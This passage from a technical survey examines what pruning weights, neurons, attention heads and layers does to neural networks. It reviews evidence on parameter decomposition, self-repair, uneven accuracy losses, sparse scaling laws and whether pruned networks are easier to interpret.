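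Earlier work on wide image-recognition networks looked for whole neurons, or units, that were surplus. In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Stephen Casper and others distinguished prunable units, which can be removed without changing the output much, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of the activity of others. Both kinds became more common as networks got wider, which helps explain why extra width doesn't reduce accuracy. The number of each kind depended on the network's architecture and training. A redundant unit is an example of dependence between activations, so removing it safely usually requires adjusting the remaining units' weights.

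### Splitting the weights into parts that are rarely needed

The recovery rank counts the directions a network needs for a whole dataset. But a language model doesn't need what it learned about German grammar to complete a line of code. Parameter decomposition therefore splits a network's weights into parts and tries to identify which parts each input requires.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It is designed to find the shortest description of the parts in use on each input, following the description-length principle discussed earlier. However, every part was as large as the original network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many parts each input could use. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used much smaller parts and tested which were necessary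 by ablating them at random. They applied the method to toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended it to transformers and found parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

The next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), covers all the attention and feedforward matrices of a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

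W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent measures how far the input points along V_c and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which makes it possible to separate computations that share neurons.

The output weights of the six-neuron network, (10, ½, ½, 3, −3, 2), can be split so that one subcomponent is (0, 0, 0, 3, −3, 0). This subcomponent takes the difference between two identical activations, so it contributes zero on every input and can be deleted. Ablating the neurons one at a time did not reveal this.

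VPD assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A separate neural network learns to predict this value from the language model's activations. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent fully or partly at that position without changing the output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

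m = g + (1 − g)·r

with r between 0 and 1, and penalizes any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

The predictions should stay the same for every combination of values of r. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be too easy a test. For any one input vector, a single rank-one matrix gives the same result as the full matrix, so a decomposition could contain a custom-made set of subcomponents for each text. Such a decomposition would pass the easy test with one subcomponent per matrix while revealing nothing about how the model works, but it would fail the stricter test because subcomponents made for other texts would interfere when left partly on.

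Nobody can try all the combinations. The 2025 method drew r at random, but random draws seldom include the worst cases. In decompositions trained this way, Bushnaq and colleagues found values of r that made the predictions worse than random guesses. VPD therefore adds an adversary, a second optimizer that searches for the values of r that most worsen the predictions. When the researchers evaluate a finished decomposition, the adversary must use the same values for every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic flaws instead of tuning the values to one text.

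Two penalties keep the number of necessary subcomponents low. The first sums |g|^p over all subcomponents and positions, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes it more like an L0 penalty. The second discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated computations. It adds about n · log₂(1 + n) for each subcomponent necessary at n positions in a batch. One subcomponent necessary at 500 positions adds about 4,480, while two necessary at 250 positions each add about 3,990 in total, so training favors splitting the subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length, since errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more damage and its values therefore need more bits. But they chose the formula largely by experiment and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

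### What the 205 subcomponents mean

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which 28 million were in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. At a given token position, an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero.

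The 28,940 dead subcomponents were spare entries in a dictionary whose size the researchers chose, so they don't show that three quarters of the model's parameters were unused. A larger dictionary could have had a larger dead share without any change to the model. An attention subcomponent consists of 1,536 numbers and a feedforward one of 3,840, so the live subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they describe. An inactive subcomponent is generally spread over its whole matrix, so its inactivity doesn't leave any particular weights unused, and it would be wrong to conclude that 98% of the parameters were unused on any one token.

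The number of components in use can also depend on the training settings. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to much larger models, using 36,864 components for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Its listed training settings include an average of 32 active components.

The figure of 205 also comes with a drop in quality. The table gives the VPD model's loss on new text when the remainder Δ is left out. "Compute recovered" is the share of pretraining the original model needed to reach the same loss.

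| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the roughly 205 subcomponents of nonzero importance, the model's perplexity rises from about 15 to 19, and it predicts text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. The 12% figure makes the damage look worse than the change in perplexity does, because a model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly later. But the parts labelled unimportant still account for a noticeable share of what the model learned.

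Stronger adversaries did much more damage. The KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's behavior.

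Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because unused circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out. Suppose 10,000 of them each contribute either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a sum of about 50. Few people would call all 10,000 circuits used for that reason. But the researchers say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better training could achieve substantially more. Until it does, the importance values are better evidence about typical removals than about every possible removal.

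The easy test can also go wrong in less contrived cases. In one example, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after an opening bracket and two letters separated by a comma. Removing one layer's attention output subcomponents from the original model, at the final position, reduced this to 0.015. The researchers then repeated the removal in a pruned version containing only subcomponents selected for this prediction. With everything else switched off, the probability stayed at about 1, so the attention layer appeared unused. When an adversary chose how much of everything else to leave on, the same removal reduced the probability to 0.021. A small subnetwork that gives the right answer can therefore omit parts that the full model needs for the same answer.

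### Parts that only look idle

The best-known examples of parts that matter only once another part is removed come from a task called indirect object identification. A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

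Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. To find it, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a similar sentence with random names, but only along chosen paths through the network. This let them measure a head's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect on other heads. The circuit works in three stages:

- Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. They do this either directly or with the help of heads that carry information from one token to the next.
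- Other heads use this information to reduce the attention that the final position pays to "John".
- Name mover heads then attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

There are also negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The circuit also includes backup name movers. They normally do little to move the right name to the output, but they take on this job when the researchers knock out the regular name movers. Ablating the backups in the intact model would therefore make them look nearly unused. Ablating the regular name movers would understate their importance, because the backups make up for part of their loss. Similarly, the model still did the task well when the researchers knocked out any single feedforward layer except the first, but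 it failed completely when they knocked out all the feedforward layers after the first.

This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, isn't limited to one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports it for individual heads in many later layers of several models, across the full range of their pretraining text. The repair was usually incomplete, and its extent varied between heads. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a method that might be expected to produce such redundancy because it rewards networks that can do without any one part.

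Counterweights, the explanation that Ahmad and colleagues offer, make it less surprising. On their account, a component's contribution to the right answer is

own + γ·s

where s is the strength of a signal from an earlier component. It is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. The term "own" covers everything the component contributes independently of that signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 without the signal, just as a backup would. In one Llama model, a neuron's contribution to true-or-false verdicts went from −0.10 to +0.25 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal.

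The same researchers also tested the indirect-object circuit. Their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven followed this formula, and all seven were counterweights. This fits the idea that some apparent backups were opposing the name movers all along, though the other three heads remain unexplained.

If the counterweight account is right, developers may be able to find some of these components before deleting anything. In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the main neuron adds its signal with the directions to which later components respond. The closer the match, the larger γ tended to be in absolute value, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Developers can compute the match from the weights alone, but they would still need an experiment to determine whether a component opposes the signal or reinforces it.

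## What does a network lose when parts are removed?

Llama-2-70B, an open language model from Meta, can lose about 40% of its layers and still do almost as well on multiple-choice questions, but removing any layers makes it worse at grade-school mathematics. The damage depends on the test, which parts a developer removes, and whether the developer then trains the model further.

### Weights, neurons and attention heads

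The table shows how several language models performed immediately after pruning and after further training. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks. The rows for weights give results for SparseGPT, described earlier.

| Removed | Model and test | Before | After pruning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of weights | LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | 26 | 7.74 |
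| 90% of weights | LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | over 1,300 | 13.41 |
| 20% of feedforward neurons | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| 35% of feedforward neurons | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 94% | 58% | 74% |
| 35% of feedforward neurons | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 84% | 22% | 51% |
| 20% of feedforward neurons | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 85% | 66% | 78% |
| 35% of feedforward neurons | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 85% | 43% | 68% |

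The rows for neurons come from Siam and colleagues, who removed the neurons that scored lowest for the target task on the measure described earlier. Accuracy fell slowly until they had removed 15–20% of the neurons, then much faster, and the smaller models lost more accuracy. The mathematics models were trained further on GSM8K's own training problems, so the recovery on other kinds of mathematics may be weaker. Removing 35% of the neurons reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's memory use from 14.3 to 10.6 gigabytes and made the model 19% faster.

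To check that their scores were informative, the researchers also removed two different random selections of neurons. Removing the low-scoring neurons hurt performance on the target task less than removing random ones, in all four models and at every level. But it hurt performance on general questions and dialogue more than the other selections did, so these neurons were not simply unused.

Small differences in these results mean little. After further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter programming model solved 49% of the HumanEval tasks with 5% of its neurons removed and 51% with 15% removed. The difference is four tasks in a single run, though Siam and colleagues take it as a sign that moderately pruned models can surpass lightly pruned ones.

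The best-known evidence on attention heads dates from 2019. Elena Voita and others used hard concrete gates to remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its translation score by only 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. Paul Michel and others found that removing many heads after training had little effect, and that some layers could work with a single head. It is unclear how far these findings apply to current language models. Siam and colleagues left attention unchanged because earlier work had found that changing it does more damage than changing the feedforward layers.

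### Removing whole layers

A block of layers that barely changes the residual stream should be easy to remove. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measure the change by the angle between the stream x before layer ℓ and the stream n layers later:

d = (1/π) · arccos( (x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n)) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+n)‖) )

This distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and ½ if they are perpendicular. The method deletes the block of n layers with the smallest average distance, which usually lies in the deeper half of the model but doesn't include the last layer. Healing, a short round of further training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, then helps the remaining layers work together.

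On MMLU, a set of four-option questions covering more than 50 subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as the researchers removed more layers, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. This happened after they removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Healing delayed the fall only slightly, but it had a large effect on the loss, which then rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, this steady rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A developer would have had to monitor both measures to detect the gradual damage and the later collapse.

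Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was more sensitive and began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning. Another possibility is that deep layers matter whenever a model has to write a long answer, because errors build up. The researchers tested this by having the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. This is weak evidence against the second explanation because even the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

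Later work found more damage to long answers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can prevent a model from benefiting from longer reasoning, while its results on knowledge tests remain stable. The pruned models got stuck in loops and reconsidered their own reasoning less often, and light fine-tuning recovered little. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), deleting a single layer sometimes caused a sharp drop in mathematics or programming performance. Removing some early layers in Qwen or some deeper layers in Llama made almost no difference, but which layers were critical varied by model and task.

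A network can use its deep layers, but inefficiently. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that nearly all layers seem to matter for the current token, but that computations in the second half depend little on one another. Deeper models appeared to spread the same kind of computation over more layers instead of building more complex steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth in a similar way, regardless of training or task difficulty, although its measures were somewhat unstable.

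### Which images do pruned networks forget?

Average accuracy can also hide large changes in individual results. In a classic study of image recognition, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, each from a different random start, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. For each class, they compared the pruned and unpruned networks' recall, the share of the class's images that a network recognises correctly, after allowing for the change in overall accuracy. They also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones.

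| Weights removed | Accuracy on ImageNet | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different most common prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only four percentage points, but the most common prediction changed for about 10% of the test images. The classes that lost recall lost more on average than the other classes gained.

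The results for light pruning are less convincing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the researchers counted a change as significant if its p-value was at most 0.05. If pruning had no effect, about 50 classes would still pass that test, and at 30% pruning only 68 did. Rounding the weights to 16 bits changed accuracy by 0.03 points but altered the networks' most common prediction for 2,019 images. Many of the images affected by light pruning may therefore be ones on which the networks were already nearly tied between classes.

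Even unpruned networks got only about 40% of the affected images right, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study with 85 participants and 1,230 images, people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) or required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44% against 9%). Some of the "forgetting" is therefore disagreement about ambiguous images. But pruned networks were also more sensitive to image damage. At 90% pruning, their accuracy was 40% lower than that of unpruned networks on the same images when one kind of random noise was added, and 8% lower when the brightness was changed.

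Uneven losses don't require uneven training data. In 2022, Good, Lin and colleagues, in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, studied datasets in which every class has the same number of images. For a class with recall R in a network with accuracy A, they calculate

(R − A)/A

and fit a straight line that predicts this value after pruning from its value before. A slope above 1 means that classes already below average fall further behind. The table gives the results for magnitude pruning followed by further training, averaged over 30 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

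| Weights removed | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 |

Gaps between classes narrowed under moderate pruning and widened under heavy pruning. Dividing by accuracy exaggerates the widening somewhat. If two classes have recalls of 90% and 70% before pruning and 70% and 50% afterwards, each stays ten points from the average, but the formula's value rises from 1/8 to 1/6. This effect is too small to explain the slope of 1.79. Even if the original networks had been perfectly accurate, the lower accuracy alone would have produced a slope of at most 1.27.

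### Uneven losses in language models

Recent studies found that accuracy can also hide other kinds of failure in language models. After Siam and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons from their larger mathematics model, it still solved 69% of GSM8K problems, but 99.7% of its outputs looped instead of stopping. The model had usually given the right answer before it started looping, so the accuracy score didn't reflect the failure. Further training raised accuracy to 81% and reduced looping to 23% of outputs.

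Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, examine what happens when a pruned model gets many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If pruning lowers a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt from 10% to 1%, the model still has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. Song and Zheng use the term "coverage" for the share of problems a model solves at least once.

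The tested models have feedforward layers made of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. The table shows how much of the original coverage remained without further training, averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests. The models had 2,048 attempts per mathematics problem and 512 per programming task.

| Half removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
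|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Neurons within each feedforward layer | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

Removing half the experts lowered accuracy on a single attempt to 93% of its original value in the Qwen model and 76% in the GLM model, but coverage did not fall. Removing half the neurons from the Qwen model did far more harm, although it left the same total number of parameters as removing half the experts, about 18.5 billion. One likely reason is that removing neurons also reduced the number of parameters used on each token, which removing experts hardly changes. The figures for removing layers do not compare models of equal size.

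Coverage can make a pruned model look better than it is. One of the benchmarks was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 2,048 times would have an 87% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a rare success among thousands of attempts is still weak evidence of reasoning. The programming results are more convincing, because a program has to pass tests.

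When a pruned model succeeds less often, it also needs more computation to solve as many problems. To reach 90% of the original model's coverage on AIME, the Qwen model needed 22 attempts per problem with half its experts removed, compared with 20 before pruning. With 80% removed, it needed 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens.

The losses also varied across problems. Song and Zheng calculated that if removing 40% of the Qwen model's feedforward neurons had reduced the chance of success by the same factor on every problem, the model would have covered 92% of the AIME problems. It covered only 63%, so pruning had made some problems nearly impossible and left others comparatively easy.

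The models' original accuracy did not predict which problems they would do worse on after losing neurons. When 30% of the Qwen model's neurons were removed, its accuracy on programming tasks it had solved on every attempt fell to 65% for those with shorter original answers and 30% for those with longer ones. Each group contained only 14 tasks, but longer answers were associated with larger losses in both models and on both programming tests. A developer could use answer length to choose problems for closer testing, although it predicted losses less reliably in mathematics.

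### Are small weights idle?

If small weights were unused, removing them would not make a model worse at any task. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on older language models by removing the smallest weights and comparing easy and hard versions of the same task. The title refers to stretches of DNA that once seemed useless but turned out to have functions.

Researchers tested the effect of pruning on tasks they had made harder by adding answer options, giving fewer worked examples, or removing helpful background text. On MMLU, the model Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% of its weights without losing accuracy if it saw five worked examples first, but not if it saw none. The researchers also compared three tests, measuring difficulty as the gap between human and model accuracy, as a percentage of human accuracy. The gap was 18% on the easiest test and 60% on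 the hardest, and pruning did more harm on the harder tests.

The comparison between different numbers of answer options is weaker than it seems, because the researchers measured losses relative to the original score. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four. If pruning reduced it to guessing, it would score 50% and 25%, a relative loss of 29% with two options and 50% with four. The harder, four-option version would appear more sensitive to pruning even though the damage was the same. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments that changed the number of worked examples or the amount of background text.

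Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with SparseGPT and Wanda, which take each weight's inputs into account when pruning. These methods improved on magnitude pruning mainly for easy tasks. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that small weights can have large effects when their inputs are large.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with RoBERTa, an older language model. The researchers either froze the small weights during fine-tuning or removed them and let them grow back. Freezing worked better. On easier tasks, 90% of the small weights could be frozen without any loss, and on harder ones up to 70%. The pretrained values of these weights were therefore useful, and fine-tuning on a single task did not replace them.

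Yin and colleagues conclude that the loss can be irreparable. Their experiments support this for ordinary fine-tuning, but longer training on general text can repair much more of the loss, as the perplexities in the first table show. The hypothesis implies that easy tasks are a poor test of whether the pruned weights were unused, but not that every small weight matters.

### When pruning improves performance

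Removing parts occasionally makes a model slightly better, as SparseGPT did with OPT-175B. Good and colleagues report that moderate pruning raised accuracy and narrowed the gaps between classes. The usual explanation, for which they cite earlier work, is that pruning improves generalisation. For example, it may remove weights that fit accidental details of the training data. But their pruned networks also received further training that the originals didn't, which may account for part of the gain.

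Song and Zheng found some larger gains in coverage. With 80% of its experts removed, the Qwen model solved 235 of the 272 problems in the Minerva mathematics test at least once, up from 226 before pruning. It solved 23 new problems but no longer solved 14 others. They suggest that pruning may preserve computation that is useful for particular topics, but they haven't tested whether the newly solved problems share a topic. Differences in grading also make the gain uncertain.

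A simpler possibility is that some pruned models vary their answers more, so they find a correct one more often over many attempts. Removing half the experts from the GLM model made its answers to the same problem less alike and less repetitive. But variety isn't always a good sign, since removing 19% of the model's layers also made its answers less alike, while the share that repeated themselves internally rose from 30% to 42%.

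### Would a smaller network have done as well?

Shrinking a large network doesn't show that it had to be large in the first place. Hooker and colleagues noted in 2019 that networks trained at a compact size from the start had not matched pruned ones. The same year, Zhuang Liu and others found that networks left by structured pruning did just as well when trained from new random weights. These results suggest that whether a network needs to start large depends on the type of pruning and the training budget.

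Pruning a larger model may not benefit a developer who already has a small one. When Song and Zheng removed 25% of the feedforward neurons from Qwen3.5-9B, its feedforward layers became as narrow as those of Qwen3.5-4B, but it did worse than the unpruned 4B model on all four tests. They also removed 75% of the experts from a model with 122 billion parameters. The pruned model matched an unpruned 35-billion-parameter model's coverage on AIME, did slightly better on Minerva and did worse on both programming tests. Neither comparison matched the models' total size or training compute. Further training might have changed the results, but the pruned models had none.

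Scaling laws offer a more systematic comparison. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In 2023, Elias Frantar and others published one for sparse models in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*:

L = (a_S(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) · (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c

Here S is the share of weights that are zero, N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity changes only the term for model size. For the same number of nonzero weights, a sparser model reaches a lower loss, like that of a somewhat larger dense model. The best level of sparsity rises with the amount of training data.

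But the sparse models in that study started out dense and lost weights gradually, so for much of their training they had more parameters than at the end. In *The Journey Matters* (2025), Tian Jin and others therefore predict loss from the average number of parameters during training instead of the final number. A model that averages 600 million parameters but ends with 300 million should have about the same loss as a dense model with 600 million parameters trained on the same data. In principle, training either model requires about the same amount of computation, but the sparse one is half the size when finished. A dense model with 300 million parameters should have a higher loss on the same data, though training it would require only half as much computation. This assumes that zero weights require no computation, which isn't true of scattered zeros on ordinary hardware.

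## Are pruned networks easier to interpret?

Whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret may depend on whether a developer removes connections or neurons. Each connection removed is one fewer to trace. But a network with fewer neurons may have to use each one to represent several concepts, which makes the neurons harder to label.

### Five concepts in five neurons, or in two

Suppose a layer has to pass on five concepts, each of which is usually absent (0) but sometimes present (1). With five neurons, each concept can have its own neuron, which takes five nonzero incoming weights in total. Anyone who sees the third neuron fire then knows that the third concept is present.

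With two neurons, the concepts have to share. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network on this problem:

h = Wx, y = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the five concepts, h holds the two neurons' values, and y is the network's reconstruction of the concepts. Each column of W gives one concept a direction in the plane of the two neurons. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, training arranged all five directions in a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

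For example, suppose each direction has a length of about 1.2 and each bias is about −0.45. If only the first concept is present, its output before the bias is 1.45, its two neighbours' outputs are 0.45, and the other two are negative. Adding the bias and applying the ReLU gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is correct. But if the first and third concepts are present together, the network outputs zero for both and 0.45 for the second, which is absent. If each concept is independently present on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about one input in 1,000, so using fewer neurons reduces accuracy only slightly.

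| | One neuron per concept | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5 | 2 |
| Nonzero incoming weights | 5 | 9 |
| Concepts that affect each neuron | 1 | 5 and 4 |

A penalty on each neuron favours the pentagon, while a penalty on each connection favours separate neurons, so the two penalties have opposite effects on how easy the neurons are to label.

A penalty on connections can also make a network that starts with only two neurons drop a concept, and the network is then easier to interpret partly because it represents fewer concepts. Two neurons can represent four concepts as opposite pairs, with one nonzero weight per concept. Elhage and colleagues observed this arrangement without any penalty when concepts were absent 80% of the time, and the network did not represent the fifth, least important concept.

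For the same kind of network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the general rule that concepts can have perpendicular directions only if they don't outnumber the dimensions. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites toy experiments in which adding neurons to a layer reduced the mixing of concepts but required more computation.

Most direct tests remove individual weights and keep every neuron, so they mainly test the argument about connections. They also start from trained networks whose neurons may already share concepts, and deleting weights doesn't necessarily separate those concepts.

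### Do more neurons match a concept?

Network dissection measures whether single units in an image-recognition network respond to concepts people have names for. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), these concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The method compares the pixels where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% with the pixels that people have labelled with a concept. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. A unit counts as interpretable if its score for some concept is above 0.05.

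This is a lenient threshold. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both sets. The score is 60/1,140, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector although 94% of the pixels it marks aren't dogs.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied this test to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They used the lottery ticket method, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round and resetting the rest to their values from early in training. They then counted the interpretable units among the 2,048 in the network's last group of layers. In three networks with different random starts, the count stayed about the same until 83% of the weights were gone, and it barely fell before 90%. Accuracy changed in almost the same way. Pruning therefore didn't make the units more interpretable, and it made them less interpretable only when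 it also hurt accuracy.

The number of interpretable units stayed stable, but some of the units and the concepts they matched changed. After the researchers removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before, so only a little over half of the original labels still applied. Retraining may have caused some of this change. The researchers didn't test for that by comparing the pruned networks with an unpruned one reset and retrained in the same way.

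Frankle and Bau kept all the neurons, so they couldn't test whether having fewer neurons would make each one harder to label. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) tested pruning on GoogLeNet and included the removal of whole filters, which are the network's units. Their interpretability score measures how well one could predict whether an image activates a unit strongly by comparing it with images already known to activate that unit strongly or weakly. A computer calculates the visual similarity between the images, so the score requires no human judges.

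The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was only 0.092, though a correlation could miss a benefit from light pruning that heavy pruning reverses. The score also has a serious weakness, because networks that were right on only 0.1% of images, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, could still score highly. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a unit can respond predictably to a colour even if the network as a whole recognises nothing.

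Retraining can also make pruning seem responsible for changes that it didn't cause. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) measured how well important neurons in the vision transformer DeiT-III distinguish one class of image from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The original network scored 0.853, and a version fine-tuned after 70% of its weights were removed scored 0.791. Fine-tuning without pruning lowered the score further, to 0.773, so the drop can't be attributed to pruning. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, the pruned network scored slightly lower than the network that was only fine-tuned.

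### Do heat maps become clearer?

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested in *Less Is More* whether pruning improves these maps for people. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. They then removed its smallest convolutional weights in stages, retrained it, and compared the original with versions that kept a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the convolutional weights. Online participants gave 37,500 answers to 7,500 tasks.

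In the first experiments, participants saw maps from two networks and chose the one that seemed more reasonable. Among those with a preference, 53.4% favoured the network with half its weights over the original, but only 47.1% favoured the one with a thirty-second of them. Participants in a larger follow-up showed almost no preference. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average advantage of the three more lightly pruned networks over the original was between 0.01 and 0.03. With 2,500 answers per comparison and a typical spread of about 1, chance could easily produce differences of 0.02. Participants also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

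In the last experiment, participants saw only the 10% of the image that the network had relied on most and tried to name the object, so their answers could be marked right or wrong.

| Weights kept | Correct answers | "Don't know" or "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| 1/4 | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 1/8 | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| 1/32 | 81.3% | 14.2% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that pruning works best when it removes half the weights, making the maps clearer and the network more accurate. But accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.4%, a difference of 14 answers out of 2,500, which could be due to chance. The drop of about four points under heavier pruning is more convincing. The effect also varied between objects. With a quarter of the weights left, recognition of parachutes fell from 88% to 71%, while recognition of dogs rose from 90% to 96%.

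Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, replaced the human judges with outlines of the objects. One of their scores is the share of a heat map's total weight that falls inside the outline. The other takes as many of the hottest pixels as the object has and calculates the share that lie inside it. The results depended on the architecture:

- The two convolutional networks had sweet spots, where both accuracy and the heat-map scores improved, after losing 15% of their weights (ResNet18) and 25.8% (ResNet50). As heavier pruning reduced accuracy, the heat-map scores stayed level or rose.
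- A transformer called Swin had a partial sweet spot at 50%, where one kind of heat map got worse. Another kind improved when 87.5–98.5% of the weights were gone.
- ViT-B-32, a second transformer, had no sweet spot. Heat maps based on gradients got worse with pruning, while maps of its attention stayed about the same.

A heat map that highlights the object may still explain little. The unpruned ResNet50 mistook a tench for a sturgeon even though its map highlighted the fish's body. A map that highlights the background can be accurate if the network relies on the background. In one of Merkle and colleagues' examples, several of the networks recognised a chainsaw partly from a person's pose and a nearby tree. The object was hard to name from their maps, but the maps also revealed a possible flaw in how the networks recognised it.

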